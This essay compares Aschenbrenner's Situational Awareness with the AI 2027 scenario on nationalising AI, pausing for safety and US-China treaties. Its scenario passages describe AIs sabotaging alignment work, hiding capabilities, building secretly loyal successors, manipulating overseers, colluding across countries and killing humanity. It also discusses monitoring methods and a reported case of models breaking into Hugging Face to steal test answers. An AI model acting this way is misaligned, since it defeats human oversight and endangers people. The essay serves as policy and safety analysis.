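That changes in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4's suspicious behaviour. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about the model, about job losses, and about the power of a private company whose aims may differ from the country's. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea when the company's staff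 protest.

The president never needs a new law, since each step builds on the 2026 contract. But a company has to agree to changes in its contract, and *AI 2027* doesn't describe the bargaining. OpenBrain might accept officials on its management committee because it depends on the White House for security and protection from regulation, or because it fears something worse if it refuses. A company with less to lose might not agree, and the government would then need a legal power to compel it.

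### How five rivals' computers end up with OpenBrain

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, could provide such a power. In AI 2027, the White House considers using it in August 2027 to give OpenBrain the datacentres of trailing companies. This is only a contingency plan. In the race ending, where the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, the president never carries it out, and OpenBrain's American rivals keep their datacentres.

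In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the president negotiates with the other American AGI companies in November 2027, after OpenBrain has given up its lead. Their leaders want to keep some power, and they are less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. They agree to support soft nationalization in return for a place in the project. The president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the AGI work of the five leading rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Another 20 per cent stays elsewhere in the United States because the clusters are too small, too important to other users or too hard to secure.

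*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the DPA may allow this, though it isn't certain. The president can make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and can control how the market distributes essential materials, services and facilities. By assigning enough computing power to one project, the president could in effect ban anyone else from training a frontier model. The result could be much the same as if the government owned the companies.

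*AI 2027* avoids the legal problem by having company leaders accept token payments for the companies' computers rather than sue. It concedes in a footnote that resistance from them would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". But a chief executive's consent may not be enough. The computers belong to the company or to a cloud provider that rents them out, and the owner's shareholders could sue if management gave away assets worth tens of billions of dollars for a token sum. Ordinary investors get almost nothing from the deal, although the leaders who agree to it get seats in the new power structure.

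The gain in compute is also smaller than it looks. OpenBrain ends up with two and a half times as much as before, which is about ten months of normal growth at the rate Aschenbrenner gives for training compute (half an order of magnitude a year). It may matter more that the merger widens OpenBrain's compute advantage over DeepCent and prevents American rivals from overtaking OpenBrain while it works on safety.

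The story's speed is another weak point. The president negotiates the deal, closes five research programmes and reorganises the industry's leadership within about a month. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will badly need a couple of years to improve security, prepare officials and build a merged laboratory that works. Superhuman AI could help with the computers and paperwork, but getting six groups of ambitious executives to work together within a few weeks would be harder.

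### What AI 2027 changed

| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Between late 2026 and 2028, before the intelligence explosion | October and November 2027, during the intelligence explosion |
| Legal instrument | Defence contracts or a joint venture, with funding from Congress | A defence contract; the DPA as well in the slowdown ending |
| Ownership | Probably private | Private, but in the slowdown ending five companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain |
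| Companies | The leading laboratories and cloud companies | OpenBrain alone, or six companies in the slowdown ending |
| Role of Congress | Pays for The Project and checks the executive | Issues subpoenas but has no part in governing OpenBrain |

On the whole, *AI 2027* delays government control and fills in the details. By the end of November 2027 in the slowdown ending, most of The Project exists. The leading laboratories have merged more or less voluntarily, officials share in running the result, and security is approaching the level needed to keep out a determined state. This happens within the period Aschenbrenner gave. In the race ending, government control is weaker than he predicted and goes no further than a committee at one company.

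*AI 2027* also differs from *Situational Awareness* on the role of Congress. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and writes that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials. In *AI 2027*, the government repeats this secrecy, and Congress learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

Much of this difference comes from who pays. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to fund trillion-dollar clusters, which would let it set conditions. In AI 2027, private investors supply the money, and the computing equipment in use for AI worldwide has already cost $1 trillion by 2026. The president therefore doesn't need an appropriation and can do much more without asking Congress.

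The government's reasons for taking control also differ. In *Situational Awareness*, it acts because it expects superintelligence to be a decisive weapon and knows that China is trying to steal it. Officials in *AI 2027* share those fears, but for months they respond by helping OpenBrain work faster and improve its security. They take part in managing the company only after they come to distrust it and its model.

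### Arguments for and against a single project

Aschenbrenner's main argument for The Project is that a private company shouldn't command such a powerful weapon. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, rather than by letting many companies have their own arsenals. Those checks have lasted for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

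This argument works only if those checks apply to the project. Courts and Congress can't oversee a programme they don't know about. A secret project run by the president and a few executives would have little in common with the institutions that Aschenbrenner admires. His proposals, such as Senate confirmation, would help, but *AI 2027* may be right that a president in a hurry would skip them.

Safety is another reason to centralise. Competing companies may all rush through the intelligence explosion because any that stopped would fall behind, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation would work, since the situation might change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent either, but he thinks leaving superintelligence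 to start-ups would be worse.

Putting everything in one project also means that one bad decision affects everything. Separate laboratories may notice dangers that others have missed, or refuse to use models that others trust. In *AI 2027*, centralisation improves DeepCent's security but gives it a single point of failure, which forces it to work more cautiously. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports greater government involvement but warns, after a year's work on the question, that a national project wouldn't be easy to set up and secure.

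Protecting AI companies from espionage doesn't require merging them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The government could do that by sharing intelligence with several companies, providing guards and setting security requirements, while leaving the companies to compete. Merging them makes more sense as a way to slow a race between American companies or to pool their chips.

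### The first steps in Washington

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted his comparison with the Manhattan Project. The first recommendation in its annual report, released on 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the same priority that OpenBrain's contract gets in *AI 2027*.

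The commission can only advise, and two years later Congress has not created such a programme. But the recommendation showed that the idea had spread beyond Silicon Valley well before 2026/27, when Aschenbrenner expected people in Washington to start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. By 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp were all talking publicly about possible nationalisation.

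The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic brought the government closer to compelling an AI company to cooperate. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act.

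In the end, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. This was almost the opposite of the threat to use the DPA, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the phrase "ample support" from the ruling and reports that Anthropic is considering its options.

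In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is too far ahead for the government to replace, so officials work with it and gradually take a share in managing it. In reality, the Pentagon could reject Anthropic because other companies had similar models. OpenAI signed an agreement to supply AI for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic. Competition between companies let the Pentagon get what it wanted without taking over a company. It would lose that ability if one company pulled far ahead, or if the companies merged.

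The dispute also supports part of the scenario's negative portrayal of the courts. The courts examined the government's actions, and Anthropic won one of its two cases, but the appeals court did not rule until about seven months after the dispute peaked. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in about that time.

### The executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave only a few partners access. This closely resembled one of the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner had predicted. The government's first formal response, an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June, was mild. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) summarises the order, which tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which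 developers would show the government their most powerful models before releasing them more widely. It also prioritises prosecuting people who use AI for cyberattacks.

The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Critics had objected that a long review would slow American companies in the race with China. Lawfare considers another worry more revealing, that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The order says it is not intended to create one. Just Security points out that the order couldn't lawfully do so anyway, because it relies on no existing statute and Congress has passed no new one.

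The agencies in charge also differ from what either work would lead one to expect. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds, while the Defense Department only advises, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helps decide which models the framework covers. Protecting banks from hackers seems to have mattered more at this stage than building weapons.

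Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration acted much more forcefully when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use of the models, and the Brennan Center (2026) calls it a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, including Americans, until 1 July.

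OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted these partners, and that OpenAI didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a general release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July officials were also deciding which companies could get early access to new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

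The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and lack of rules, under which a president could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor.

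The administration's motives are harder to judge because of its feud with Anthropic. Mythos was a real security concern, but the government was fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which officials intervene company by company without clear rules.

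The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but hasn't published it. Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company in it can still share models with foreign governments. He considers the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The label seems fair for the summer of 2026, when one company lost permission to offer its models and another waited for approval. Without the framework's text, it is hard to know how much choice companies have now.

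These measures support the prediction in both works that the executive branch would take the lead, and the scenario's prediction that it would do so without Congress. But the government has mostly tried to control who can use finished models, whereas The Project and the Oversight Committee control how companies build them. A company that can't release a model can still use it for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

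Washington has been stricter about public releases than the government in *AI 2027*. In the story, outside testers find in July 2027 that Agent-3-mini could help amateurs make biological weapons, and officials believe that terrorists who stole its weights might destroy civilisation. The White House lets OpenBrain release it anyway. The real government forced a company to withdraw its models a year earlier, mainly because of their hacking ability.

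Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and write rules for any future restrictions. Under those rules, a president could block a model temporarily but would have to disclose the decision, and companies could challenge it in court. Members of Congress have introduced two bills to deal with dangerous models, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Aschenbrenner expected legislation to be too slow for an intelligence explosion, and it plays almost no part in *AI 2027*.

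## Whether a national lead buys safety and human control

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly so that someone has the authority to slow down. He argues that if the United States is far enough ahead of China, it can stop in the middle of the intelligence explosion, make its AI safe and still win. Leaders in *AI 2027* face that decision with a two-month lead, and in one of the two endings they refuse to stop.

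### Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year lead

Situational Awareness treats winning the race and surviving it as parts of the same task. Controlling AI much smarter than people will raise new technical problems, and solving them may require a delay of perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion. Alternatively, the leader could keep going but move much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. To do either, the leader would have to give up some of its lead, or "cash in" parts of it, as Aschenbrenner puts it.

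A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it started with a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner therefore expects that a country only two months ahead would "almost certainly race", even through the most dangerous period.

Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead because superintelligence could produce cheap new means of mass killing, and the leading country would have more time to build defences against them. This argument holds even if AI turns out to be easy to control.

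A national lead can keep the AI itself under control only if researchers can solve the technical problem in the time available, leaders are willing to give up some of their advantage, and the government that ends up with superintelligence is a safer owner than the alternatives. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to the technical problem. In its summary, which Bmann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, he describes controlling much smarter AI as an unsolved but solvable problem and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic."

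In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next generation of AI. Alignment measurements are ambiguous, and there are signs that the new system might go wrong. A three-month delay would help, but new intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He doesn't say what the officials should do. *AI 2027* makes a very similar dilemma its turning point.

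### The evidence against Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but where OpenBrain can't check the answers, this part ends up rewarding claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's rules.

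The older Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, finds the first warning sign in September 2027. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Researchers' probes, which look for patterns of internal activity associated with particular thoughts, also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated work. But probes give false alarms, and although other experiments show that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss a scheming AI, they don't show that Agent-4 is one.

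In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A lead is supposed to give them time to stop, but this one is so short that protecting it becomes their main reason to continue.

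Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI models in OpenAI's internal testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. This real warning was less frightening than an AI plotting to control its successor, but it was clearer because the misbehaviour was not in doubt.

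### The two votes

After the Agent-4 memo leaks in October 2027, the new Oversight Committee hears arguments for and against a slowdown. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or got a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests a compromise of continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

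In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which understands office politics better than any group of people does. Agent-5 can identify what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure that none appears. The committee still has the authority to slow down, but it no longer gets the information it needs to decide whether to do so. A lead therefore helps safety only while people can still find out whether their AI is safe.

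In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they have to write to one another in English. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise.

The researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies cannot coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The team also uses a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, and discovers that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret an AI model's internals but hid this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

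Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but researchers would quickly notice any serious plotting. This transparency makes it less capable, so it speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, as the scenario assumes, overall progress falls by about 70 per cent, from about 35 times the normal pace to about 10 times.

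By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain can stay competitive because the president has given it most of its American rivals' compute. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Switching to a safe model has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, and superintelligence arrives four months later than in the race ending.

These figures fit Aschenbrenner's argument quite well. OpenBrain uses its lead to work on safety and gets a trustworthy model, and a six-month lead would have been long enough for this work. But the result depends on researchers solving, in about three months, a problem that nobody has solved yet. They face the same pressure again in April 2028. AI systems have written most of the safety case for the superintelligent Safer-4, and some of the researchers beg for more time to check the model. OpenBrain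 continues because DeepCent is close behind, and in the story Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

Both endings of AI 2027 begin with the same evidence and the same two-month lead. If two committee members switched sides, the committee would make the opposite decision. The length of the lead affects how much the country would give up by stopping, but it doesn't determine what the committee decides.

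### Who would command superintelligence

Even a perfectly controlled AI has to obey someone. Aschenbrenner fears chief executives controlling superintelligence, and fears that unvetted laboratory employees could misuse it unnoticed. He would rather rely on the state's chain of command, because laws, courts and tradition already keep the US military from seizing power.

One of the restraints Aschenbrenner relies on is that generals can refuse illegal orders, but robots and AI systems might not refuse them. He sees this danger in China, where he thinks a dictator could use perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police to permanently end the risk of coups and rebellions. Such machines would also remove this check on an American president. Government control of AI protects the country from a rogue company executive, but it would need new safeguards against abuse by the government itself.

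AI 2027 portrays both company executives and government officials as people who might seize power. By November 2027 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leadership includes government officials and executives from several companies, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world. A footnote describes how an executive or the president could justify a seizure of power to themselves as a defence against the other. The executive thinks the president will soon demand the AIs' personal loyalty, so the company must act before he does. The president thinks that nobody voted for the chief executive who controls the AIs, and that he should reassert democratic authority first and find a long-term solution later.

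An appendix to AI 2027 describes how someone might use AI to seize power. The simplest way is a military coup. Once drones and robots are stronger than the human armed forces, whoever their AI obeys holds power. A leader could also work through politics, by replacing staff with loyal AIs and using superhuman AI advice to outmanoeuvre opponents, who might get no such advice or advice that the AI had secretly made worse. Elections could continue while the AIs faked the results or manipulated public opinion.

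To gain that control, a few executives or security staff could train the AIs to be secretly loyal to them, and have those AIs build the next generation with the same loyalty. A president could instead claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief. Also, if OpenBrain's Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, tells them to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make their successors secretly loyal to him alone. The appendix suggests that this probably wouldn't be illegal.

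Nobody in the story attempts a coup. Some of the people who could are too decent, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain made Safer-1's reasoning readable to keep AI under control, but this also gives some protection against a human coup, because the reasoning can reveal a hidden loyalty to a person as well as a plot by the AI.

The Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, then adds its own rules. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and its formally approved orders override those of individual leaders. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the project's records of conversations with its models, so nobody can easily get secret advice on how to defeat the others.

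These rules protect committee members from one another but give the public much less protection from the committee. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties the same access to AI, partly from idealism and partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election. Humans keep control in this ending, but only a very small group holds it. A footnote compares the committee to what the writer C. S. Lewis called "Conditioners", people able to shape all later generations as they please.

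The appendix also suggests protections that don't depend on the committee. Developers could train military AI to follow the law, test whether it would help with a coup, and have it leave unclear constitutional disputes to human soldiers. They could also share some powerful abilities widely, so that no faction had much better AI than everyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a project prepare for internal power grabs and separate the people who measure risks from those who manage them. The Project could adopt nearly all of this. The AI Futures Project has since gone further, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to spread power across more companies and countries.

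### When a larger lead leads to caution

With a longer lead, a country sacrifices less by pausing, and that sacrifice is the main objection to stopping Agent-4. The lead is most likely to help when leaders already take the danger seriously, have good intelligence about how far behind their rival is, and believe the lead will last through the pause. Whether it lasts depends on the rival's speed. During a pause, a rival moving as fast as DeepCent does in August 2027 could make up 12 months of ordinary progress in just over two months, although a country that far behind might not have the AI needed to move that fast unless it stole it.

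A lead can also make leaders more eager to continue. In AI 2027's race ending, DeepCent has fallen three months behind by November 2027, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees to continue. Their lead has grown by half, but they are no more willing to use it to pause. Their decision is imperfect evidence about human leaders, because Agent-5 is already manipulating what they know. Three months is also much less than the two years Aschenbrenner wants, and neither work shows what leaders would do with a lead that long.

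Still, Aschenbrenner's own argument gives the leading country a reason to race. If the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a country close to that point may see a pause as a risk to a victory it has almost won. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the president has slightly better AI than China in February 2028 and believes that it is aligned. He chooses to build up enough of an advantage to defeat China, although his AI has also presented a deal as an option.

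The country behind may become more reckless too. In the same ending, DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. Chinese leaders settle for a quick alignment method that seems likely to work, and it fails. Aschenbrenner recognises that China might take less care than America. A larger American lead could tempt China to take even less care, and careful work at OpenBrain doesn't make DeepCent's AI safe.

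Competition at home also limits how long a company can pause for safety, because its lead over domestic rivals may be shorter than the country's lead over China. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a variant of AI 2027 in which two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. With that lead, OpenBrain would lose first place if it paused for six weeks, even if China were a year behind. Aschenbrenner similarly says that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to give up some of their lead.

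Some people in the industry now agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing "at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Executives and researchers are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Experts cited by Fortune say a company that slows down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want neutral rules and a way to verify that others follow them.

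### What Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic has nevertheless tried slowing down by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that companies must slow down to let safety work keep up. In November, he followed this with proposals for legislation and some voluntary steps (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants to stay ahead and use some of the lead time for safety.

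Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

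The six-week delay will probably do little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is about 95 per cent less than the full six weeks, mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. But the estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, and Anthropic says the delay is meant to make it safer.

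Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models. Lifland predicts that if this continued throughout the intelligence explosion, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models were needed, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

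Amodei's proposed law would do more, requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that if the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A lead of 6 to 12 months could absorb either delay, provided China didn't speed up.

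The larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires.

| | American lead over China | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Two years, if America protects its lead | Perhaps six months |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (fiction) | Two months | About three months to replace Agent-4 with an aligned model |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | 60 to 90 days for each new model, at first |
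| Lifland | Much shorter than the time needed | Many years |

Aschenbrenner gives the six-month figure as an example, without calculating it. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

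That last resort is close to Aschenbrenner's plan. If solving alignment takes six months, a country with a secure lead of a year or two might do it alone. If it takes many years, no lead described in either work would be long enough, and a slowdown would have to include China.

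## Allies, treaties and the end of the US–China race

Aschenbrenner expects a deal with China, but only once the United States is sure to win. He wants democracies to build superintelligence together and then offer other countries a share of the benefits on American terms. In *AI 2027*, Washington keeps its allies uninformed and turns down China's offers. Both of the scenario's endings include a peace agreement, but AIs negotiate it, and in each case at least one government doesn't understand what it is signing.

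### Aschenbrenner's offers to allies and rivals

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes a close alliance of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. Each country promised not to use the weapons against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their role in making chips, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry. The allies would control the whole supply chain and act as a check on how superintelligence was used.

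The Quebec Agreement is also a warning to allies. Few members of Congress knew about it, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb. An ally that gave its best researchers to The Project would want a promise that would still hold after a change of government in Washington.

Aschenbrenner proposes a looser arrangement for everyone else. He models it on Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the inspections and non-proliferation treaty that followed. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to attack them with it. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value.

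Sharing nuclear technology had risks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may be safer to share, because a country can use a model on American servers without having the weights. But Washington could cut that country off at any time, so countries that gave up their own projects would depend heavily on American goodwill.

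American power would back the arrangement. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to stop Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build weapons, by force if necessary. The United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would "decisively win". It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept the same limits as other countries. He thinks Chinese leaders would have no better option by then, and that an offer might stop them from attacking the Western project in desperation.

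China would have little reason to trust this plan's promise of non-interference, because a country with the military dominance Aschenbrenner describes could break it whenever it liked. Chinese leaders might prefer to attack while they still had a chance. An earlier deal would give China more power to enforce America's promise, but Aschenbrenner doesn't think such a deal would last.

### The breakout argument

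Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the dangers of AGI seriously only when they also understand its power, and by then the United States and China will each fear that a lag of months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to cheat on the treaty or leave it to gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond, and each would worry that the other was about to do the same. He points out that countries have struggled to keep climate agreements, which he considers a far easier problem.

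Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be less stable than the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built more could still not win a war. If both had agreed to have none, the first to build a few would have had enormous power. An AI treaty would, in his view, have the same weakness, because a small secret effort could overturn the balance. Rapid technological change makes this worse. At the pace of August 2027 in *AI 2027*, two months of secret research would produce 26 months of ordinary progress, so even inspectors who came every quarter might arrive too late.

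Breakout is easier if a country can do it secretly. Aschenbrenner expects the largest clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. But instead of building a new cluster, a country could switch existing datacentres from permitted work to AI research, and the change wouldn't show up in satellite images. A treaty would therefore need to provide for monitoring what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

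### Allies, strikes and rejected offers in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them. The company takes "deploying" to mean releasing a model to the public, so in May 2027 the British know nothing about the models it uses internally. In August, the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to Agent-3 because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

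The press leak in October reveals that the allies have seen only obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Some Europeans later call for an AI effort of their own, but Europe is too far behind.

AI 2027 may underestimate America's allies. Chipmaking depends on Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which could threaten to stop supplying America. The threat would have little immediate effect in October 2027, since OpenBrain's existing chips would keep running, but it would be much stronger a year or two earlier.

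In August 2027 the White House also asks the Pentagon to plan military strikes on Chinese datacentres as a last resort if America's lead is in danger. The United States doesn't carry them out in either ending. Meanwhile, American diplomats study an arms control treaty. They note that large datacentres are easy to detect and that nuclear treaties could be a starting point, but officials prefer to extend America's lead. China, which is behind, is more interested in a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats achieve nothing.

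In the race ending, China offers a pause in November, partly because the General Secretary fears that America could soon overthrow his government and Chinese safety researchers have alarmed him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. Most Americans favour talks. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to offer a deal in a situation much like this one, but here the president refuses China's offer because his side is winning.

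The two works make opposite predictions about how a winning country will act. Aschenbrenner thinks American leaders will be generous because they will want to avoid provoking a desperate attack. The president in *AI 2027* sees no reason to share a victory that seems close, though by then Agent-5 is influencing what he knows.

### The sham peace of 2029

In the race ending, an American and a Chinese AI make the first agreement between the two countries without any human knowing. DeepCent-2, a Chinese model that is slightly superhuman in early 2028, realises that Agent-5 is taking over the American government, because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

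Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs persuade their own side that America is doing the same. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which by the end of 2028 are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the governments agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of both countries. International monitors watch America and China replace the chips that run the old models.

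The replacement does happen, but Consensus-1 has the goals of the two misaligned AIs that designed it, and the treaty lets them avoid fighting each other, as they intended. Nobody could verify Consensus-1's goals, because the monitors could check only which AI the chips were running. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

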